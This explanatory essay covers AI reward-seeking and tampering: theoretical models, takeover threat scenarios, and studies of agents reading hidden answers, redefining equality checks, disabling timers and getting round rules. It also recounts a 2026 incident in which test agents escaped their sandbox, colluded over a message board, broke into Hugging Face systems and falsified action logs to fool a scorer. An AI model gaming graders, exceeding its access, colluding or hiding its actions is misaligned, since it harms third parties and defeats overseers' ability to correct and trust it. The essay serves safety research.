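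Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward function, though access to the function does not guarantee a gain. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave every state the maximum reward would have no reason to change it. Their analysis assumes that the agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards, and that some working reward function always exists. They think current agents mostly lack the capability for serious tampering and expect the problem to grow as agents improve.

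They also study designs that would remove the incentive to rewrite the reward function, rather than the opportunity. A standard agent scores each future state by the reward function it will have at that time. An agent using "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function), which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, scores all future states by the function it has now, so rewriting the function later doesn't raise its total score. As long as nothing can alter the reward function, both agents maximize the same total.

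Removing this incentive does not ensure good behavior. In the grid example, a current-RF agent that plans for changes in its own future choices leaves the tiles alone, but it avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. A version that plans as though its reward function will never change leaves the tiles alone and does not avoid the user. The safety of these designs depends on further assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent.

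### An agent that does not yet know what its reward is

The agents discussed so far know which quantity they maximize. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider an agent that has to learn this. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is true by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Until it can do that, it can't distinguish the two hypotheses from its own experience, just as its developers can't distinguish them with their tests.

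The paper's conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in its reward, rests on six assumptions about the agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that its reward is the physical signal.
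4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, the agent can probably manage it, given a rich enough set of actions.
6. It can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Narrow access can undermine several of these at once. An agent that only observes and moves chess pieces has no way to test a camera, and Cohen thinks it would probably not take the physical-signal hypothesis seriously. He expects economically useful agents to differ, because most useful work involves the real world. In an article that The Decoder carried, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

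Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) starts from a training method instead of an idealized agent. In its scenario, a company trains one powerful model on many different tasks, such as programming, writing novels and forecasting, and rewards it according to human feedback and other measures of performance. The paper also assumes that companies are racing to build stronger models. As *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* summarizes, they take only the relatively obvious safety measures that would not seriously delay the product or raise its cost.

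Cotra argues that a model trained this way would come to understand how people score it. While people control the scoring, its best policy is to do what they rate highly, which is usually the task but sometimes a convincing imitation of it. Once people depend on many copies of the model and can no longer correct them, seizing the scoring process could earn it more reward. Takeover is Cotra's best guess for what happens if nobody makes a specific effort to prevent it. In the *Appendices*, she says she would still expect it eventually even if developers tested for unintended behavior and trained it away. Her scenario does not require a reward-seeker, because she thinks a model with some other objective could also have reasons to take control.

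### Does training produce reward-seekers at all?

Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning agent as any agent that optimizes a reward signal, so they take reward-seeking as given. Alex Turner challenged that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward in modern training changes a system by strengthening whatever internal computations came before it, and that the system need not represent reward or aim at it.

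In his example, a person presses a button to reinforce an AI each time it puts trash in a can. The AI's computations at those moments are mostly about trash, so the button strengthens habits of recognizing and picking up trash. Later the AI learns how the button works and could press it, but nothing in its training has reinforced plans to do so. It might even avoid the button because pressing it would change its aims, much as a person can refuse a drug they know would feel extremely rewarding.

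On this view, the period when reward is out of reach could help produce task-seekers, because a system that has never tampered has never had a tampering plan reinforced. But Turner's argument does not establish that the system will care about the task as its developers understand it, since the reinforced habits could serve some other proxy.

Cohen has replied that some tasks require a system to work out how reward arises. A system that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to use the score to learn what counts as success. To do this well, it must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and Cohen expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere. The example shows that tracking reward can be useful even to an honest player. But it doesn't show what the player would do with access to the code that keeps score, since someone who watches the score closely may still want to win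 by playing.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offered a different kind of reply in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They ask which "cognitive patterns" (pieces of internal processing that influence a system's actions) would cause training to select them. Their causal graph connects a pattern's actions to the consequences that decide whether it survives. Simplified to a single line, it runs:

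action → finished task → recorded score → reward → reinforcement of the pattern → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

Each arrow means that one event helps to cause the next. A system can aim at different points along the line and still take the same actions in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that fit high-scoring behavior:

- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment or at something that closely causes it, such as reward.
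- Schemers aim at a later consequence, such as long-term power, and seek influence in deployment as a means to it.
- "Kludges" are collections of aims and habits tied to earlier points, which together happen to produce high-scoring behavior.

Turner's trash-collecting AI would be a kludge, so the model is consistent with his point that reward does not automatically become a system's goal. Under the model, though, this does not make reward-seeking unlikely. A motive to earn reward applies to every task and needs no long-term plan, whereas a schemer also needs the reasoning that connects its distant goal to good behavior now. Redwood Research suggests that if training never uses part of that reasoning, that part may deteriorate, leaving a fitness-seeker.

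The disagreement depends partly on how closely M tracked T during training. Wherever a flawed test or a biased rater made M depart from T, a system that thought about its grader could get slightly more reward than one that thought only about the task. Repeated selection across many of these small gaps could favor reward-seeking, even if the system never controlled its reward. If M tracked T perfectly, reward-seeking would have no such advantage.

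The model also leaves out how a system's motives might change if it reflects on them, which could matter more than selection. Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly tell a system during training to exploit the tests. Exploiting them then counts as following instructions, so a system that wants to do as its developers ask can score as well as a reward-seeker.

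### Other aims close to reward

Reward-seeking is one of several kinds of fitness-seeking that Redwood Research distinguishes. The others also produce the same behavior as task-seeking under ordinary conditions, but different behavior when a system gains different kinds of access.

| What the system seeks | Why it does the task | Access that could end the match |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current episode | Good work earns reward | Control of the reward used in training |
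| More reward than other attempts at the same task | Better work improves its relative score | A way to sabotage the other attempts |
| Influence in deployment | Developers deploy models that work well | Control over which model they deploy |
| A good appearance to its developers | Good work usually looks good | A reliable way to hide poor work |

When training gives one reward at the end of an episode, a system that seeks the return on a single action also behaves the same as one that seeks reward over the whole episode. Real systems probably have a mix of these aims, with unclear boundaries between them.

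Honest behavior after gaining write access to reward does not rule out every kind of fitness-seeker, because they seek different targets. Suppose a bug lets a system overwrite the reward that training uses to adjust its parameters, but not the score in the log. A system that seeks the logged score has no reason to exploit the bug. One that seeks the reward used in training would exploit it even if its program failed the tests and its logged score was low. A system that seeks influence in deployment might pass up the same bug if it expected its developers to notice and replace the system.

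Fitness-seeking also differs from habits that inflate a score. A model that has learned to write the expected answer into a program whenever a test is faulty is reward hacking, but it may not be looking for new ways to raise its reward. If it gains access to the score record, that habit won't lead it to use the access. A reward-seeker that understands the record has a reason to use it, even if it has never encountered one before.

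### Would a reward-seeker secure its reward by force?

A system that cares about keeping its reward may need to do more than change it once, because people could notice the change and restore the old score or shut the system down. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that the agent is invulnerable and let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. It already has the maximum reward, so the only thing left for it to do is make sure the reward continues.

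Cohen and his coauthors extend this reasoning to the world outside the agent. An agent trying to keep the camera reading 1 for as long as possible could always use more resources to make an interruption slightly less likely. Redwood Research calls a similar danger "outcome enforcement". A fitness-seeker might achieve its goal with little effort if people cooperate, but a sufficiently capable one could come to treat force as more reliable.

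As in the earlier example, if cooperation gives a system a 99 percent chance of the full reward and a failed takeover gives it nothing, a takeover is the better option only if it is more than 99 percent likely to succeed. A weak system therefore has no reason to use force. But a system that could almost certainly win might attempt a takeover over a small worry that people would withdraw the reward. Generous treatment raises the threshold, but it cannot protect people from a system that is more confident of winning than of their continued cooperation.

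Redwood Research's analysis is partly skeptical that seeking reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world, because the aim is so modest that people could often satisfy it easily. An episode may also end before a takeover could succeed, and separate instances may have no reason to help one another earn reward. By the time a system could defeat humanity, reflection or competition might have replaced its original motive with a more ambitious one. A takeover would be no less bad for people in that case, but the claim that reward-seeking itself caused it would be weaker.

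Cohen's version applies better to an agent that plans over a long future and values every increase in the probability of reward than to a system for which a high score on a short task is enough. The latter might tamper with its record and then have no further use for power.

### Offering control of the reward openly

If lack of access hides the difference between reward-seeking and task-seeking AIs, developers could grant the access on purpose. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its parameters and training process inside an isolated container. They then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum or does something else undesirable. They do not have to disguise the situation or hide what they might do afterwards.

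A system that cares only about reward on the current episode should in theory accept an offer of reward, even if it knows that accepting will stop its developers from deploying it. A task-seeker doesn't have this reason to accept. A system that seeks influence in deployment has a reason to refuse, because it must be deployed to gain that influence, and so does a schemer that needs to stay in use. The test is therefore aimed at one kind of misaligned system and could miss others that would give up reward now to be deployed later.

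The test can also miss a reward-seeker, because the AI may suspect that its developers will interrupt it as soon as it starts to change its reward, and then train it not to. Suppose a real offer would give it a reward of 1, a false offer 0, and honest work 0.8. It would then accept only if it were more than 80 percent confident that the offer was real. A reward-seeker with 60 percent confidence would refuse, just as a task-seeker would. If honest work would give it only 0.2, 60 percent confidence would be enough for it to accept, so the test is more sensitive when the AI expects to do badly at its ordinary task.

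A positive result can also mislead. An obedient assistant might treat the offer as a request and set the reward to the maximum because it thinks the developers want it to. The developers could reduce this ambiguity by saying plainly that they would rather it didn't, but that it is free to.

Developers might make their offers more believable by building a reputation for honesty or by training the AI to trust such statements, but Redwood Research warns that both approaches may fail. Training directly against bad results is risky because a reward-seeker could learn to disbelieve the next offer instead of losing its interest in reward. Redwood Research also notes that, even without such training, a developer who withdraws every model that accepts will tend to keep the ones that refuse, including models that did not believe the offer and models that wanted to be deployed.

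## What have models done when they could influence their own scoring?

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) investigated whether language models would go as far as altering their own reward. Researchers have since found models reading hidden answers and rewriting their grading code. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's servers, apparently to learn how a benchmark would score them.

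These are all cases of reward hacking, but the behavior alone doesn't reveal the objective behind it. It has three main explanations:

- Reward-seeking. The system exploits the scoring because it expects to earn reward that way.
- A learned habit. Training rewarded a trick, and the system repeats it without working out whether it will pay off now.
- A misunderstood task. The system is a task-seeker that took the score to be the task. It would have solved the problem properly if it had understood that the user wanted this.

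Changing one part of the setting at a time could tell them apart:

| Change | Reward-seeker | Learned habit | Misunderstood task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns that the tests no longer affect its reward | Stops exploiting them and looks for what does | Keeps exploiting them | Keeps exploiting them if passing still seems to be the task |
| The user makes clear that only a real solution counts, but hacking would still earn reward | Keeps hacking | May keep hacking | Stops |
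| An unfamiliar way to raise the score appears | Uses it | Overlooks it | Uses it if it seems to be allowed |

The user's request is informative only if the system still expects hacking to earn reward, because a reward-seeker that expects a penalty for ignoring the user will also stop hacking.

### Reading hidden answers

Some experiments let a model look for answers but give it no direct way to change its score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) puts coding agents in a read-only environment with no network connection. The tasks are hard enough to encourage cheating, but the agents can only search the machine they are on and cannot rewrite the tests.

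*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, on a computer where the researchers had planted a file containing the solution. They made the file harder to reach over six levels, from trivial to find to encrypted and buried in a dense tree of folders. Each model had 30 runs at each level. The average hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5 each hacked in all 30 runs at the easiest level and in none of the 150 runs at the other five.

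A developer who had tested those two models only at the harder levels would never have seen them take the answer, even though they took it whenever it was easy to find. But the experiment doesn't isolate lack of opportunity, because the file was on the computer at every level and getting it at the harder levels also took more effort and skill. The motive is also unclear, since a model that came across an unprotected file might have thought it was part of the task materials.

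*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) changed the instructions instead, testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 89 tasks under four versions of the prompt. Each task came with a hidden solution and held-out tests that the model could open. The model hacked in 14 of 88 completed runs (15.9 percent) with the first version, 5 of 87 (5.7 percent) with the second, and none of the 177 with the other two. In all 14 runs where it hacked under the first version, it read the tests, and in 6 of them it also opened the solution.

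The last version of the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol not to read the contents of the folder that held these files. The model could still have read them but did not. That fits both a task-seeker that had not previously realized the files were off limits and a reward-seeker that expected someone to check.

Other models found ways around the same instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied one of the grader's input files into its own working folder. GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the instruction forbade reading them but not running them. It had evidently noticed the rule, which makes its behavior harder to explain as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

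### Access to the scoring code

A model that can edit its tests has more direct control over its score. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives an agent a programming problem in a folder where it can view, change and run every file, including the test cases and the script that applies them. The agent can solve the problem, write a program that looks up the expected answers, or edit the test files so anything passes. To detect cheating, the designers hold back a random 30 percent of the original test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that only looks up the visible answers should fail these. The hidden tests can reveal that an agent cheated but not why, because a reward-seeker, a habitual test-exploiter and a confused task-seeker would all fail them in the same way.

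METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measured how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked its scoring on two sets of software and AI research tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On HCAST, one of the sets, an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, where it could see the entire scoring function, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run.

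In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program. The model found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step the grader needed to measure the running time. In another case, it redefined "equal" so that every comparison with the right answer came out true. This has the form of reward tampering, since o3 altered part of the process that produced its score.

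Lack of opportunity would predict a difference in this direction between the two sets, but METR points to other possible causes. Seeing the scoring code made it an easier target, but may also have given o3 the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different supporting software for them. METR also looked for hacking in different ways on the two sets and thinks it may have missed a significant number of cases. A cleaner comparison would run the same tasks with the scoring code hidden, visible but not editable, and editable.

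METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood the task. After o3 produced one hacking plan, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its hacks did match what users intended, so misunderstanding may explain some of the hacks.

On one of the RE-Bench tasks, METR then tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to almost 90 percent, and METR thought the model could probably tell the stakes were contrived. Even so, a model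 that had only misread the task should have hacked much less after these instructions.

Reward-seeking and habit are harder to tell apart. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. A reward-seeker that understood this would have had nothing to gain from hacking, but one that thought it was still in training would have had a reason to hack. On one programming task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like behavior o3 might have learned by hacking in training. Looking for answers that aren't there fits habit well, but a reward-seeker that had often found stored answers in training might also look for them.

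METR's human testers, who could earn money for high scores, provide a baseline. METR knew of only one who had hacked in the way the models did. But the testers also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions. They might have manipulated code more often if that had been the only way to cheat.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Adding an instruction to a prompt is a weak test of reward-seeking because a capable model may recognize the test and adjust its behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that when a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and sided with the user.

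Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs through training instead. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described what a grader rewards and what some other authority prefers. They then trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version the grader rewards one style of code and the users prefer another, and in the other version these preferences are reversed. If f is one of the two styles:

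grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the users don't) − (rate of f when the users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

For example, if a model used f 80 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that always followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that wrote the same way in both cases out of habit would have a gap near zero. The method can therefore distinguish these motives without giving a model any control over its reward.

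The opposing authority is necessary because beliefs about one authority can spread to another. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. The model learned from documents that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that writes what a grader likes may similarly be assuming that users want the same thing.

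To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps were in favor of the authority each version had learned to please.

They then studied several checkpoints of o3, saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents taught it either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

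| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy if tested only under that belief. Reward-seeking better explains the result than a fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what. A misunderstanding of the task is also less likely, because the model sometimes acknowledged that the grader's preferences conflicted with its developers' wishes and followed the grader anyway.

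The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either kind of training than it had before, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The gap between the two versions is therefore better evidence than either rate alone. The researchers also can't rule out that other differences between the documents favored one authority. The results come from training checkpoints on particular evaluations and may not hold for the released o3.

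Their definition of reward-seeking is also broad enough to include any system whose behavior depends on its beliefs about a grader, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer that pleases graders to avoid correction would show the same gap. The experiment also does not show that a model with a large gap would tamper with its reward if it could, since following a grader's preferences is less drastic than taking control of the grader.

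### How learning to hack affects other behavior

Redwood Research had separately trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the trained model's gap on a neutral question of coding style at 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The trained model had therefore become more sensitive to graders in a choice that involved no cheating, which a narrow habit of exploiting tests would not explain. The gap grew far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that, by Redwood Research's assessment, had learned the hacking less strongly.

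Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking can make a model misbehave in situations unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Inoculation prompting, which permits the hacks during training, partly reduced the effect. This suggests that the model also learns something about what its hacks mean, since permission should have mattered less if it had learned only a habit of exploiting tests. But Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculation still led to unwanted behavior elsewhere.

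Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the representation influenced what the model did, though a model might also use it to work out what the task requires.

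### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym gained far more access than the company had intended. ExploitGym is a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken in. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with tools such as a command line and a way to install software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the public internet and prevent them from contacting each other, but they all installed software through the same internal service.

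According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents used that service to leave messages for one another and exploited weaknesses in it to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that had leaked online and used them to break into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and about 700 joined the attack. The agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that left the forbidden folder alone in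 all 88 runs of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*.

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, despite many attempts, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This fits the earlier threshold for tampering. A reward-seeker gets nothing for honest work on an impossible task, so any chance that tampering will succeed is enough reason to try it. But agents with the other two motives would also have had more reason to look for alternatives when the intended method failed.

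### What were the agents trying to achieve?

Early reports were relatively charitable. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark and might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report also says they were trying to find solutions online, but calls this reward hacking.

METR concluded instead that the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. They held back from submitting it because they believed the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent most of their joint work over the following days looking for a way to deceive or alter the scorer, and METR concluded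 that the attack grew out of this effort. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up a check of this kind, so METR believes that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag. Their mistake is some of the strongest evidence for reward-seeking in the incident, because a simple habit of taking any available answer would have led them to submit the flag at once. Instead, they acted on a detailed and false belief about what would earn a passing score.

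The agents are unlikely to have misunderstood the task. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw and included a warning that any other method would fail, and they discussed this rule at length. METR found that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in anyway.

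Training probably instilled habits as well. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on, and that some of it had earned reward. In one run, an agent gained access to a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. In rare cases, agents had also learned to collaborate through improvised channels, and training had reinforced this. The internal research model had trained while an earlier message board existed.

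The agents' attempts to conceal what they were doing also suggest habits from training. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of them. When they explained why, they were always trying to deceive the automated scorer, never a person. But they seemed unconcerned that their written reasoning openly described the deception, even though a scorer with full access could have read it. METR suggests that they may have learned this indifference in training, since OpenAI tries not to train on a model's reasoning.

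Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cares only about reward on its own episode has no reason to take this risk. Agents that had already seen the illicit flag believed the scorer would disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose, but they also had nothing to gain for themselves. A learned tendency to help other agents explains the behavior better, and METR found a general inclination of that kind. An aim that extends beyond the agent's own score would also explain it. The incident therefore fits a mixture of habits and concern with the score better than it fits pure reward-seeking.

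METR's account can only partly settle the question. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and did not study how the behavior had arisen in training. They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

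In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and supporting software of its public products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This shows that the behavior depends heavily on context, but the experiments don't separate the possible causes. The new instructions may have told the agents more clearly what to avoid, and if the software also limited their tools, some of the drop could be due to lost opportunity.

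A more informative experiment would keep the same tools and impossible tasks and change only what the agents believe about scoring. If one group believed that the scorer checks only the flag, reward-seekers in it should submit the flag immediately and ignore the records. If another group believed that honestly reporting an impossible task earns full marks, reward-seekers in it should report the task and stop. Agents acting from habit would keep probing their surroundings in both groups.

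## When does access to resources and new options change what an AI does?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access, information and collaborators within a few days, so the incident can't show what effect access alone would have had. An older experiment with a simple game-playing agent varied little except the supply of one useful object.

### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. The agent picked up any key it came across. Reaching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. The agent earned reward for every chest it opened and nothing for keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

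In the key-rich mazes, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of the keys. The detours earned nothing and delayed the remaining reward. Occasionally the agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and it spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They measured the effect by average return, which was much lower in the key-rich mazes than in the training mazes. They do not report how often the agent collected more keys than it could use.

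A rebuilt version of the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the role of scarcity easier to see. There the intended objective gives credit only for chests, and a proxy objective gives credit for keys as well. Suppose that each key and each chest is worth 1 under the proxy:

| Maze | Best plan for chests only | Best plan for keys and chests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Collect 3 keys, open 3 chests | Collect 3 keys, open 3 chests |
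| 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect 3 keys, open 3 chests | Collect 10 keys, open 3 chests |

With three keys, both plans earn 6 under the proxy. With ten, collecting the extra seven raises the proxy score from 6 to 13 but doesn't raise the intended score. The match in mazes with few keys is only approximate, because the proxy rewards fetching keys a little earlier than is best for opening chests.

Adding more keys revealed the difference between these two objectives, even though the trained network and the set of moves stayed the same. During training, an agent that valued keys would still have collected three keys and opened three chests if it had been given a perfect map, a full account of the rules, or better maze-solving ability, because there was nothing else to collect.

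Scarcity also kept the agent from learning that surplus keys are worthless, because in training there was a chest for every key. An agent that valued only chests, but had learned to expect every key to open one, might collect too many keys in the same way. The experiment shows that a shortage of keys concealed how the agent would behave with plenty of them, but not whether a mistaken objective or a mistaken expectation caused that behavior.

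A related result suggests that a small amount of variety in training can make a large difference. In CoinRun, another game Langosco and colleagues used, an agent that had only seen coins at the right-hand end of a level kept running to the right when the coin was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, other agents learned to pursue it far more reliably. Training on a few mazes with plenty of keys might have helped the key-collecting agent too, but developers can only add such cases for resources they have thought of.

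### Counting the goals that favor more options

Surplus keys are useful only to an agent that values keys, but money, computing power and network access are useful for many purposes. Several theorists have argued that a capable AI would therefore seek these resources whatever its final goal, an idea called instrumental convergence.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a room with one exit, to outcome D, and going right leads to a room with three exits, to outcomes A, B and C. The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it enters. If we know nothing about its goals, we can treat all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. D comes first in 6 of them, and A, B or C comes first in the other 18. An agent that cares only about where it ends up should therefore go right in three cases out of four.

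The same count applies to a system that gains an option. Suppose it starts with A, B and C, and an operator then makes D available. D is the best option in 6 of the 24 rankings. If the operator had added nine options, one of the new ones would be the best in three quarters of the rankings.

A good record with the old options does not lower these figures if the rankings are random. Suppose developers want A and keep only systems that choose it over B and C. Eight of the 24 rankings have A above B and C, and D comes first in two of those eight, which is still one in four. Real training could do better, because whatever leads a system to prefer A to B and C may also lead it to prefer A to D, but the count alone gives no reason to expect this.

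### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems based on this kind of counting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R gives each state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

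They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect under the reward function R. Then:

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the left room in the example has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the right room 3/4, the average of the best of three.

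The theorems also require a symmetry in the environment. Swapping some states in pairs must turn every future open after going left into one open after going right. In the example, we can swap the two rooms with each other and D with A. Turner and colleagues prove that under this condition, and if the agent can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side, going right tends to be optimal. "Tends" means that if we take any reward function and list all the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states, at least as many of them make going right strictly better as make going left strictly better.

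This result holds at every discount rate, but the tendency can vanish for a short-sighted agent. At γ = 0, the agent in the example considers only the reward in the next room. If rewards are random, each room is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the extra exits make no difference.

Few realistic environments have such an exact symmetry. The broader theorem compares only the places where an agent can end up, so it applies to many more environments. However, it covers only perfectly far-sighted agents, which maximize their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Shutdown usually counts as a single state that the agent cannot leave, whereas an agent that keeps running can settle in many different states. So for most reward functions, a perfectly far-sighted agent does best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1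 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

They also show that more power is not always worth pursuing. In one of their environments, a short route leads to two outcomes, and a detour leads to those two and a third. With random rewards, the detour offers more power at γ = 1 (3/4 against 2/3), but the short route is optimal two-thirds of the time because the best outcome is usually one of the two it reaches.

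The theorems cover optimal agents that can observe everything in a finite environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide information from the agent, and that developers do not pick reward functions at random.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It instead requires that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings redirects it from one kind of outcome to another. The settings might be a utility function, the reward function used in training, or a number.

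In one example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders make death the best outcome, and the other four favor one of the fruits. In each order that favors death, swapping death's utility with either fruit's produces an order that favors survival.

In general, suppose every setting that leads a procedure to choose from set X can be rearranged in n ways that lead it to choose from set Y, and the rearranged settings are all different. Then at least n times as many settings favor Y as favor X. The procedure doesn't have to choose well, and even one that picks outcomes at random is retargetable from death to survival, because survival covers two of the three outcomes. A "stubborn" procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable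 in this way.

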